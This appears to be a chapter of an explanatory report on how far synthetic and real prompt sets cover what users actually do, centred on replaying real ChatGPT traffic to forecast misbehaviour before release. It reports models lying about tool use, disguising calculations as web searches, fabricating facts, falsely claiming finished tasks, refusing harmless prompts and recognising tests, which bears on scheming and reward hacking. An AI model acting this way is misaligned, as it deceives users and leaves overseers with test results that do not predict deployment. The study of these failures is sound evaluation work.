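If no real conversations are available, a developer might try to estimate the gap by comparing two generators. The method, capture-recapture, comes from ecology. A biologist catches and marks 100 fish, lets them go, and later catches another 100. If 20 of these have marks, the first catch was probably a fifth of the population, so the lake has about 500 fish. In general, if two samples find *n*₁ and *n*₂ distinct members and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

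*N* = *n*₁ · *n*₂ / *m*.

Suppose one generator's prompts fall in 300 cells, another's fall in 200, and 150 cells contain prompts from both. The estimated total is 300 × 200 / 150 = 400 cells. Together the generators cover 350, so about 50 seem to be missing.

This works only if finding a cell with one generator makes it no more likely that the other will find it too. Suppose there are 1,000 cells, and neither generator can produce 600 of them because both write only single messages in English. Within the 400 they can reach, the generators may be independent, and the overlap will be the same 150. The estimate is still 50 missing cells, when the true number is 650. Even without a shared blind spot, the estimate will be somewhat too low, because both generators find common situations easily and this increases the overlap.

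Simulators are likely to share blind spots. Mehri and colleagues compared their simulators with each other and found a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.10 in 30 percent of 552 comparisons, with the closest matches usually between models from the same family. No simulator had a divergence from real users below 0.246. Mixing two simulators that behaved differently helped a little. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence in coding to 0.226, from 0.246 for the better of the two alone, but this is still about eight times the divergence between real users.

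In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) estimated how many useful fragments of instruction for a prompt their search had yet to find. They drew fragments from web searches, a language model's suggestions and the output of an existing prompt optimiser. They used a related formula by the statistician Anne Chao, which adds *f*₁(*f*₁ − 1) / (2(*f*₂ + 1)) to the number already found, where *f*₂ is the number of fragments seen exactly twice. They caution that the estimated total tends to be too low, that their draws were not fully independent, and that the estimate covers only fragments their sources could eventually produce.

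Capture-recapture also estimates how many cells are missing, not what share of conversations falls in them. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas note that ten bugs in an obscure menu may affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. Similarly, 50 missing cells could account for a tenth of a developer's traffic or almost none of it.

The comparison is much more useful if one of the two lists comes from real users. A random sample of their conversations doesn't share a generator's blind spots, because no generator chose its contents. The proportion of those conversations that fall in cells the generator also reached is a direct estimate of its recall. The estimate uses the same 2,000 conversations as the audit.

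## How well do real conversations serve as the standard of comparison?

The audit of the Cebu chatbot uses 2,000 real conversations to find out what users do. This assumes that October's conversations will resemble next spring's, and that the sample includes every kind of conversation the developer cares about. OpenAI has tested the first assumption on a large scale by replaying old conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave.

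### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues described this method, deployment simulation, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (June 2026). They draw user messages at random from the recent traffic of a model already in use, keep everything that came before each message, and have the new model write a reply in place of the old one. An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. For each kind they do track, a grading model with fixed instructions marks every new reply, and the share it flags is the forecast rate after release. Once the new model is released, they run the same graders on its real replies to check the forecast.

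Each sampled item is a user message with its history, so a conversation with 41 user messages has 41 chances to enter the sample, compared with one for a conversation with a single user message. The message about box 12 and the pills could therefore appear in the sample, with its forty earlier messages and its mixture of languages, even if nobody at the company had imagined such a conversation.

A sampled conversation helps only if someone notices what goes wrong in it. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but overlooking a danger that a user mentions in passing was not among them, so a reply that dealt only with box 12 would probably pass every grader. The researchers acknowledge that good coverage requires both enough conversations and an audit sensitive enough to find the failures.

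The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, when OpenAI deployed the reasoning models GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories concerned forbidden content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine concerned dishonest conduct, such as lying about the use of tools. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts before the release. They revised these forecasts after the release, when they had improved the simulation, but did not look at the outcomes until the revisions were fixed.

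### How good the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual safety tests, which uses real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and covers only forbidden content. In 13 cases, the real rate of some kind of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92 percent), and the safety test did so in 7 (54 percent).

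Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to the prompts on that topic, so the test predicted no change each time. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 8 and the hard prompts in 9, both little better than chance.

The comparison shows an advantage of choosing real prompts at random over choosing them for difficulty. The hard prompts also came from real users, so the 54 percent is not a score for synthetic prompts. Williams and colleagues consider the hard prompts a strong representative of traditional tests, but they did not make forecasts from any synthetic set. Their result therefore does not show how much worse a good synthetic set would have done.

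The simulation also forecasts the rates themselves. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's summary of the research, gives a median error of 1.5-fold. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

That sounds accurate, but many rates barely change between models, so a developer could do well by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than this assumption. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* against the observed rate *r* with

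−[ *r* · ln *p* + (1 − *r*) · ln(1 − *p*) ],

which is lowest when *p* equals *r*. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. The table shows some of the categories, with rates per 100,000 replies. In the last column, a positive number means that the simulation did worse than assuming no change.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual | Difference in score (× 100,000) |
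|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | +7.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | −6.0 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | −10.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Sum over all 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

Common misbehaviours dominate this score. Without fabricated facts, the sum would be about −35, in the simulation's favour. The result is therefore weak evidence that the simulation adds nothing, but the method has not yet clearly beaten a forecast that takes no effort to make.

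Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5-fold. This comparison favors the simulation, because choosing categories that changed a lot guarantees that a forecast of no change will be wrong by at least 1.5-fold. A developer also doesn't know before a release which categories will change that much. Still, the simulation can be useful, as when it correctly predicted that the rate of lying about tools would triple.

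The forecasts that the researchers registered before GPT-5.4's release did not significantly beat either comparison. The revised forecasts clearly beat those from the hard prompts (*p* = 0.006), but the lead shrank (*p* = 0.047) when the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts. They had seen the outcomes by then, and they say the corrected result should not count as confirmation.

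### A transcript without its tools

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Assuming the rate had not changed from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

A forecast can fail because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations from after the release. Because the conversations were the same, any remaining difference from the real rates had to come from the simulated environment or from chance. They also isolated the effect of the change in traffic by comparing GPT-5.4's replies to those conversations with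 its replies to GPT-5.2's conversations.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had been perfect, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was the software they used to run the model, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since replaced it. A user situation includes the tools and the setting, so even a complete transcript can leave out part of it. So can a synthetic prompt that describes a form-filling tool the model can't use.

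GPT-5.2's conversations came from December 2025 and January 2026, and GPT-5.4's from March. All came from the same product, after the same exclusions, so the two samples should give similar rates. A synthetic set of single messages in English differs from real traffic much more than these samples differ from each other. The experiment did not test a difference that large, so it does not show that the mix of conversations hardly matters.

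OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median 1.2-fold error from the simulated environment. OpenAI measured this by having GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The figure covers only forbidden content, not calculator hacking or other tool misuse. OpenAI did not check its forecasts for GPT-5.5, the model in between. By the time the real rates were available, the simulation had changed so much that OpenAI considered a fair comparison infeasible.

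Agents are harder to simulate because their tools act on a world that keeps changing. Williams and colleagues could not run an unreleased model on live systems, so they had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. When the simulating model had no extra help, a judge picked the simulated continuation as the real one in 11.6 percent of pairs. The researchers then gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge picked the simulated version in 49.5 percent of pairs, where 50 percent would mean that it could not tell the difference.

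### Prompts that look like tests

Real conversations have another advantage over most tests because a model is less likely to identify them as a test. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to classify complete conversations as real use or a test. They also had monitors read the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote while producing its replies.

| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about grading or oversight |
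|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| Coding tasks (MonorepoBench) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's private question set | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

Scheming means secretly working against the developer's or user's wishes, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. Across the traditional tests, GPT-5.2 identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the conversations as tests.

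A model can recognise a test when asked without thinking about it while answering. GPT-5.2 identified nearly every mathematics problem as a test, but its reasoning on those problems never mentioned alignment testing. The format often revealed that a prompt was a test, for example an exam-style question or a request for a file with a standard name. The 26.8 percent for scheming comes almost entirely from one of the 15 tests in that group, which supplied more than half of the samples. In eight of the others, the monitor found no mention of alignment testing.

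A prompt that a model can recognise as a test is a form of overcoverage, because it presents a situation that no user brings. This would be harmless if models behaved the same way in tests as elsewhere, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. A low failure rate on recognisable prompts may therefore describe only how the model behaves when it believes it is being tested. Similarly, if training prompts share a style that real messages lack, the model could learn to behave well only when it sees that style. The study can't show whether this happens, because its traditional tests were mostly exams, coding tasks and staged temptations, and included none of the ordinary synthetic chat prompts that developers use in alignment training.

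Real openings may not keep this advantage as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 percent of them, compared with 2.8 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76 percent in the original traffic. That traffic came from several models, so it is only a rough baseline. A judge picked Astra's simulated version as the real one in 42.6 percent of pairs, below the 50 percent expected by chance, which suggests that the simulation still contained some clues.

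Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer flags. Its apparent improvement therefore doesn't depend on the tasks where it wrote that it might be being tested, although a model can suspect this without writing it down.

### Old public conversations as a substitute

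Researchers outside the companies, who can't replay private traffic, can use WildChat instead. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of its conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply in each. Forecasts from WildChat missed the real misbehavior rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those from recent ChatGPT traffic. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a given category, and were right 63.9 percent of the time.

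Conversations with models that were two or three years old can still reveal a new model's failures, if they contain ordinary situations that provoke them. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in the companion blog post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, note that about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they sampled had no more than two user messages, and that 3 percent consisted only of a greeting. Even so, replaying them with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at about the rate later seen in real use, though the older models didn't have that failure.

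The blog post reports larger errors than the paper. For dishonest conduct and similar failures, the average error in the WildChat forecasts was 3.6-fold in the blog post and 2.5-fold in the paper. When the grader could not see the model's private reasoning, as is usual for outside researchers, the figures were 4.0 and 3.1. Sheahan and Carroll explain that they analysed five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3 to the paper's three. They also tracked a slightly different list of 19 categories. The two sets of figures therefore don't contradict each other, but the difference shows how much an average error depends on which models it includes.

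Sheahan and Carroll report that forecast errors were about 37 times as large in six categories they connect with agents, including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, as in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6-fold, because these six are among the eight categories used to calculate that average. A few extreme errors could produce both figures if the researchers averaged the errors in different ways. Errors in the six categories were also significantly larger on another measure, which allows for chance in rare events, so the finding that they were larger is more trustworthy than the 37-fold estimate.

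Even this comparison understates the problem for agents, because the real rates came from ChatGPT, where people use agents far less than in OpenAI's coding product, Codex. WildChat is a usable but rough standard of comparison for a prompt set about ordinary chat, but it can't serve as one for a prompt set about form-filling, because it has few conversations in which a model can take an action.

### Why a synthetic test gave almost the same ranking

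Sheahan and Carroll also compared four companies by sending 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 of the companies' models and having GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They checked the resulting ranking against published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models with synthetic conversations. Petri's conversations run over several turns and are designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resistance to oversight, so they have little in common with typical WildChat prompts.

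Eleven models appeared in both sets of results. The two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs, and their rank correlation was 0.973. On its face, this suggests that a synthetic test can measure the right thing without realistic situations.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and say they don't know which is correct. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend mainly on common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. In that case, both tests measure general quality and provide little evidence about rare, serious failures.

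Part of the agreement may have a simpler explanation. Models improve over time on both measures, and any two measures with that trend will rank old and new models in much the same order. Comparing models released in the same month would be a harder test.

The judge is another weakness because it is an OpenAI model and may favour other OpenAI models. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and found almost no change, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. They also had to use release dates to infer some of the model names in the Petri results.

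Agreement between two tests about how models rank is weak evidence of coverage. If every model overlooked a passing remark about pills in half of the conversations that included one, both tests could still rank the models correctly without containing any such conversations.

### What real traffic leaves out

Williams and colleagues excluded temporary chats, conversations by OpenAI's employees, business accounts, Codex, and API use from their ChatGPT study. They also left out conversations with attached files, which their software couldn't handle. The GPT-5.6 forecasts likewise exclude conversations that go beyond text. The study of coding tasks sampled only tasks for which OpenAI still had the full state of the code.

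Checking a forecast after release doesn't reveal these gaps, because the researchers applied the same exclusions to the conversations they checked it against. Suppose 30 percent of conversations are excluded and the model fails three times as often in those as in the rest. The true failure rate is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times the measured rate, even if the forecast matches the measured rate exactly.

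Users who don't allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models are also missing. They are this field's closest equivalent to people who don't return a survey. Someone about to discuss an illness or a crime has more reason than most to change that setting or open a temporary chat. Sheahan and Carroll raise a similar worry about WildChat, whose users agreed to publish their conversations. Neither study could measure how much the missing conversations differ, and the *Literary Digest* poll shows that such differences can cause larger errors than a bad sampling list.

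A log also can't include conversations with people who don't yet use the product, such as Cebuano speakers when a chatbot handles Cebuano badly. Their conversations will be scarce both before and after the release, so the forecast will look accurate.

New abilities create situations that no earlier conversation contains. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it wrote new tests and added safeguards. Earlier models tended to stop at obstacles, so records of their work would have contained few examples of what happens when a model keeps trying. Williams and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden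 change in models' abilities.

In a replay, the new model also writes only one reply, and all the earlier replies come from the old model. The simulation therefore can't show whether a better model would have asked about the father twenty messages sooner. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but their experiments were preliminary and measured overall rates of misbehaviour, not what happened in unusually long conversations.

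Traffic changes even when the model stays the same. Misbehaviour rates typically varied more within one model's period of use than from one model to the next. Some of that variation may have come from OpenAI's updates to the product. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations are probably the best to sample, although a longer period would be less vulnerable to seasonal changes, such as the start of the school year.

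Finally, some events are so rare that a sample of real conversations will probably miss them. OpenAI says that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 10 million.

The same limit applies to the finding that GPT-5.4 introduced no new kind of misbehaviour. With a sample of about 700,000 conversations, the researchers could rule out only behaviours that occur at least once in roughly 35,000 replies, and they had to assume that their audit would catch anything that appeared ten times or more. The evidence for that assumption is thin. Calculator hacking is the only new misbehaviour the audit is known to be capable of finding, and the researchers established this after the fact.

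### Summaries and usage studies

A developer who can't let staff read or replay conversations could use summaries. In Anthropic's Clio, a language model summarises conversations, an algorithm groups similar summaries, and analysts see descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. To protect privacy, Clio hides groups that come from too few users.

Such a system can draw on conversations that a company could never publish, so it can show that a whole area of use is missing from a prompt set. It is much less suited to finding rare situations. If it hid every group with fewer than 1,000 conversations, a situation that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would stay hidden in a sample of a million, because it would appear only about 100 times. A summary may also drop the detail that matters. "Help with an insurance form" accurately describes the conversation in Cebu but leaves out the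 pills. A developer also can't replay a summary with a new model to see whether the model fails.

Usage studies, which count what people ask chatbots for, have similar limits. A developer can check whether a prompt set has the same share of health questions as a published study, but a match would not show whether the set combines features the way real prompts do.

A study's own filters can also change what it appears to show about users. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched a version of WildChat with 3.2 million conversations for questions about digital security and privacy. They removed non-English conversations, conversations flagged as toxic, and duplicate prompts. After further cleaning, 1.7 million prompts remained, and they identified 14,727 of these (about 0.9 percent) as related to security or privacy.

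Kim and colleagues closely read 450 prompts from WildChat. A third asked for general knowledge, and 6.9 percent sought help with attacks or other harmful acts. These figures don't estimate how common such requests are in WildChat, because the researchers drew 50 prompts from each of nine categories regardless of the categories' sizes. They had also already removed the toxic conversations, where harmful requests are probably more common. The sample suited their aim of describing the range of questions, but a developer who copied its proportions into a prompt set would reproduce the study's sampling choices rather than the mix of requests in WildChat.

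They also treated each prompt as if it stood alone. To check whether this mattered, they examined 100 conversations that contained at least one security or privacy prompt, and found that only 10 of the 171 such prompts depended on earlier messages. But the classifier that picked out those prompts was given each one without its history. It would usually have missed a message that becomes a security question only in context, so the true share is probably higher. A study of health questions that used the same method might well find the woman's forty-first message, because it mentions heart pills, but it would leave out the forty earlier messages that show whose pills they are and what she has been trying to do.

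## How can a known gap be closed?

Suppose an audit finds that long conversations make up 10 percent of the Cebu chatbot's traffic but hardly any of its synthetic prompts. The developer may not have to fill every gap, since training on responses that give reasons can carry over to situations the prompts lack. For the gaps that matter, survey researchers have long used three methods: weighting the cases they have, drawing on a second sampling frame, or deciding in advance how many cases each cell must contain.

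### Reweighting

The simplest weighting method, post-stratification, gives every case in a cell the weight

(the cell's share of the population) / (the cell's share of the sample).

Suppose the developer has 10,000 test prompts, and the model fails in 0.1 percent of short conversations and 3 percent of long ones. The true failure rate is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.39 percent. The table shows what weighting does when the test set has few long conversations and when it has none.

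| | Few long prompts | No long prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Long prompts | 100 | 0 |
| Weight of each short prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Weight of each long prompt | 10 | – |
| Expected estimate, unweighted | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Expected estimate, weighted | 0.39% | 0.10% |

With 100 long prompts, weighting removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. Most of the 0.39 percent comes from about three failures, and the estimate is only as precise as one from roughly 1,300 randomly chosen conversations. Kish's design effect, a common formula for this loss that the *balance* package reports, would give 5,500, which is too high because the formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the outcome. In this test, the heavily weighted prompts are the most likely to fail.

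Weights are less useful for training. They can make each long prompt count eleven times as much as a short one, but the model still trains on only 100 different long conversations and may memorise their details.

Weighting cannot make up for missing long prompts if the set has none. A missing combination of features is easy to overlook with raking, a popular weighting method that matches only the total for each feature. Suppose 10 percent of real conversations are in Cebuano and 10 percent are long. A set with 1,000 short Cebuano prompts, 1,000 long English ones and 8,000 short English ones matches both totals exactly, so raking does not change the weights, even though the set has no long Cebuano prompts.

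### A second frame

A survey that calls only landlines misses people who have only a mobile phone. Adding a frame of mobile numbers reaches them, but neither frame reaches adults with no phone, whom *Wireless Substitution* (Blumberg and Luke, 2025) tracks alongside mobile-only households in the United States. A combination of frames misses whatever every frame in it misses. If two frames each miss 10 percent of the population, the combination misses nothing if their gaps don't overlap, 1 percent if the gaps are independent, and the full 10 percent if they coincide.

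*Multiple frame methods for combining data sources* (Lohr, 2025) notes that overlapping frames can improve coverage and increase the sample from small groups, but that the estimates depend on strong assumptions. *Multiple-frame surveys for a multiple-data-source world* lists several, including that the frames together cover the population and that the researcher knows enough about their overlap. Unless the developer corrects for overlap, a situation that two generators both produce will appear too often in the prompt set.

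A second language model is usually a poor choice of second frame, because models tend to share blind spots, and pairing complementary simulators has brought only a small improvement. Customer support complaints, or conversations written by people in Cebu who care for a parent, are much more likely to have different gaps. These sources also need regular updating, as *Sampling for business surveys at Statistics Canada* (Hidiroglou, 2025) notes of business survey frames. For example, complaints collected before the form-filling tool existed won't include any about it.

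### A minimum for every cell

In stratified allocation, the researcher divides the population into cells and decides how many cases to draw from each. A developer can use it to guarantee a minimum everywhere and give more prompts to cells where a failure would do more harm. If there are *n* prompts in all, *k* cells and a minimum of *m* per cell, one reasonable rule gives cell *c*

*m* + (*n* − *k* · *m*) · *W*(*c*) · *H*(*c*) / Σ *W* · *H*,

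where *W* is the cell's share of traffic and *H* is the harm of a typical failure there. The table applies this to 10,000 prompts with a minimum of 500 and invented values for harm.

| Cell | Share of traffic | Harm per failure | Prompts in natural proportion | Prompts under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 90% | 1 | 9,000 | 5,755 |
| Long conversations | 9% | 2 | 900 | 1,551 |
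| Form-filling with tools | 0.9% | 10 | 90 | 1,026 |
| Danger mentioned in passing | 0.1% | 200 | 10 | 1,668 |

The right minimum depends on the purpose of the set. For testing, a cell needs about 300 prompts before a result of no failures can rule out a failure rate above 1 percent. Training may need far fewer. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, took a training set for detecting toxic messages and added one to five examples of each kind of content it lacked. Performance rose with each addition, but most of the gain came from the first few examples. This is a reason to try small numbers first, but the same numbers may not be enough for noticing a danger that a user barely mentions, which is much harder than detecting toxicity.

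A quota sets how many prompts the generator must write but doesn't make it better at writing them, so the developer should count prompts after filtering and check that they belong in their cells. In the earlier example, only about 20 of the 1,000 requested variations of the woman's conversation survived.

### Rewriting real conversations

Starting each prompt from something a person wrote is one way to avoid the generator's habits. In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) have a model rewrite every example in a real dataset to meet a stated condition, such as containing no personal information, while changing as little as possible. For the woman in Cebu, the model could replace the names, the insurer and the town but keep the forty messages, the two languages and the remark about the pills.

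They tested the variety of the results on an extreme source, 100,000 pairs of messages from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrote each pair to remove the toxic content and, for comparison, wrote 100,000 short conversations from scratch. The researchers then measured the average overlap in word pairs between two examples. The score was 0.0037 for the original messages, 0.0038 for the rewritten ones and 0.012 for the conversations from scratch. The rewritten set therefore kept nearly all the variety of the original, while the purely synthetic set repeated itself about three times as much. Rewriting also lowered average toxicity from 0.19 to 0.13, slightly below the 0.14 of the synthetic conversations.

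The result is good evidence that rewriting preserves variety. It is weaker evidence that purely synthetic data has to be repetitive, because the model wrote generic chats rather than arguments from a political forum. The comparison would have been fairer if the model had been asked for the same kind of material. The measure also can't show whether small but important details survive rewriting.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether the rewriting preserved facts. A model trained on the rewritten messages correctly answered 92 percent of questions about facts from the original threads. But Gemini was instructed to pick out those facts as part of the rewriting task, so the questions leave out anything it overlooked, and it could easily overlook a remark about pills.

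The condition for rewriting also has to suit the prompt set's purpose. Removing all toxic content would make sense for a general training set, but a safety set needs the harmful requests.

### Privacy and consent

Real conversations contain things that people would not want a model to repeat. Jiang and colleagues tested a method for removing personal information on more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of it. The method removed 99 percent of the items and made fewer needless changes than a commercial detection service, which found 53 percent. A smaller model trained on 10,000 examples did even better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so rewriting a large dataset would cost less.

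Gemini wrote the test sentences, with one item of personal information inserted into each, so the 99 percent may not hold for real conversations. Even if it does, 10,000 of every million such items would remain. People can also be recognisable from a combination of details, none of which identifies them alone. For example, a small town may have only one family with that insurer, that illness and a father who hides his pills. Jiang and colleagues leave to future work the problem of private facts that can be inferred from several details together.

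Consent to let a company use a conversation to improve its product doesn't necessarily cover publishing that conversation, even in rewritten form. Researchers who work with public collections can limit further exposure. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026), which uses WildChat, shares conversation identifiers and labels but none of the conversation text. A developer could do the same when it lets outsiders check an audit.

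### Borrowing the habits of real users

A developer can also copy only users' writing style and apply it to new tasks. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) provides 7,275 profiles for imitating real users, built from WildChat. GPT-4o read each user's conversations and wrote up to 15 instructions for imitating that user, such as leaving out final punctuation, usually with examples from the user's own messages. Each profile also lists any personal details the researchers could find or infer, such as age and education.

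The test of the profiles used 600 WildChat conversations. A simulated user pursued the same goal as the real user, given either the profile or only a description of the goal. GPT-4o then judged whether the simulated and real users matched in five respects.

| Respect | Match with goal only | Match with profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality and emotion | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language and style | 6.2% | 26.2% |
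| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How the user gives information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge raises both averages but does not distinguish the two simulators. With technical knowledge excluded, the match rises from 6.9 to 33.3 percent, a larger improvement from a much lower start.

The test is also easier than imitating a stranger. Zhu and colleagues removed examples that came from the conversation being tested, but they kept the instructions. Only 70 of the 600 tests used a profile built entirely from other conversations. In the other 530, the simulator may have followed instructions derived partly from the conversation it was trying to match. GPT-4o also wrote the profiles, played both the user and the assistant, and judged the result.

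Simulators have improved since. On the same test, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports a score of 94.0 for a small model trained to simulate users and 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), training on real conversations also brought conversation length closer to that of real users. WildChat users took 4.31 turns on average, compared with 7.85 for simulators given a persona and a goal, and 6.01 for simulators given the same kind of information and trained on real conversations.

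Zhu and colleagues then used the profiles in τ-bench, the customer-service test, with six models simulating the customers. The agent's success rate fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shopping tasks. In one case, a terse customer asked the agent to cancel the reservations "as listed", and the agent cancelled four instead of two. An agent trained with such customers might learn to ask for clarification before acting.

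These averages are unreliable, however. The largest fall on shopping tasks, 15.5 points, came from gpt-oss-20b, which the researchers say ignored the instructions containing the profile. Without that model, the average fall is 1.1 points on shopping tasks and 5.3 on airline tasks. The simulator also caused some of the failures. One simulated hesitant customer was supposed to refuse a cancellation but agreed immediately, so the test failed the agent for doing what the customer asked.

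### Caricatures and invented variety

The alternative to a profile from real data is an invented persona, and models often exaggerate these. τ-bench's original instructions include descriptions like "You are extremely distraught". Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B responded with stage directions about sobbing, while GPT-4o wrote only that it was upset. With such descriptions, GPT-5-mini's messages were more than twice as long, and the share containing words of frustration rose from 2.1 to 16.7 percent. If a developer fills the cell for people in distress this way, the model will learn to recognise overt distress.

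An invented persona can also have too little effect. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) gave models a full profile that implied a trait without naming it, then checked whether the trait appeared in their behavior. The trait appeared in all four settings (a survey, a chat, a website and a desktop program) in only 37.9 to 64.3 percent of cases. A count of prompts by persona may therefore include many different personas that behave alike.

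Real profiles avoid some of this, but they also have a narrow sampling frame. Zhu and colleagues kept only English conversations with GPT-4o that had at least three substantial turns, which left 21,637 of 3.2 million conversations. Most of the users were young, and only 38 profiles were for people aged 55 or over. The inferred details are also often wrong. Only 55.6 percent of the inferred ages, and 64.4 percent of all the inferred details, matched what users had said about themselves. Such guesses can attach a stereotype to a real person's way of writing, and they are intrusive even when they are right.

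*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a method that learns a continuous range of user behaviour from real conversations and samples new simulated users from it, whereas RealUserSim can only reuse people already in its collection. This could fill cells between known users, but it can also produce users unlike any real person. Mehri and colleagues found that simulators already produce behaviour that real users don't show, so a developer would need to compare the new users with a fresh sample of real ones before counting them as coverage.

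### Finding gaps inside the model

All these methods need somebody to notice what is missing. *Qwen-Scope* instead uses the model's internal activity to find gaps. It trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks this activity into many features, each of which responds to a narrow kind of content. For one layer of Qwen3-8B, this gave about 65,000 features. A language model described the features and rated their relevance to safety. *Qwen-Scope* then identified the relevant features that none of its existing safety examples activated, wrote prompts from their descriptions, and kept the prompts that activated them. The new prompts covered 99.74 percent of the target features.

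They also compared these prompts with random synthetic safety prompts under the same budget. Each model in the table trained on 50,000 general examples as well as the safety examples shown.

| Safety examples | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 random synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
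| 4,000 existing, 4,000 aimed at missing features | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Training on the targeted prompts came close to the accuracy achieved with a set fifteen times as large. But the whole gain over random prompts came from fewer needless refusals, and slightly more attacks succeeded than with random prompts. This accuracy measure gives equal weight to needless refusals and harmful answers. If the developer considers a harmful answer more than about four times as bad as a needless refusal, the random prompts produced the better model.

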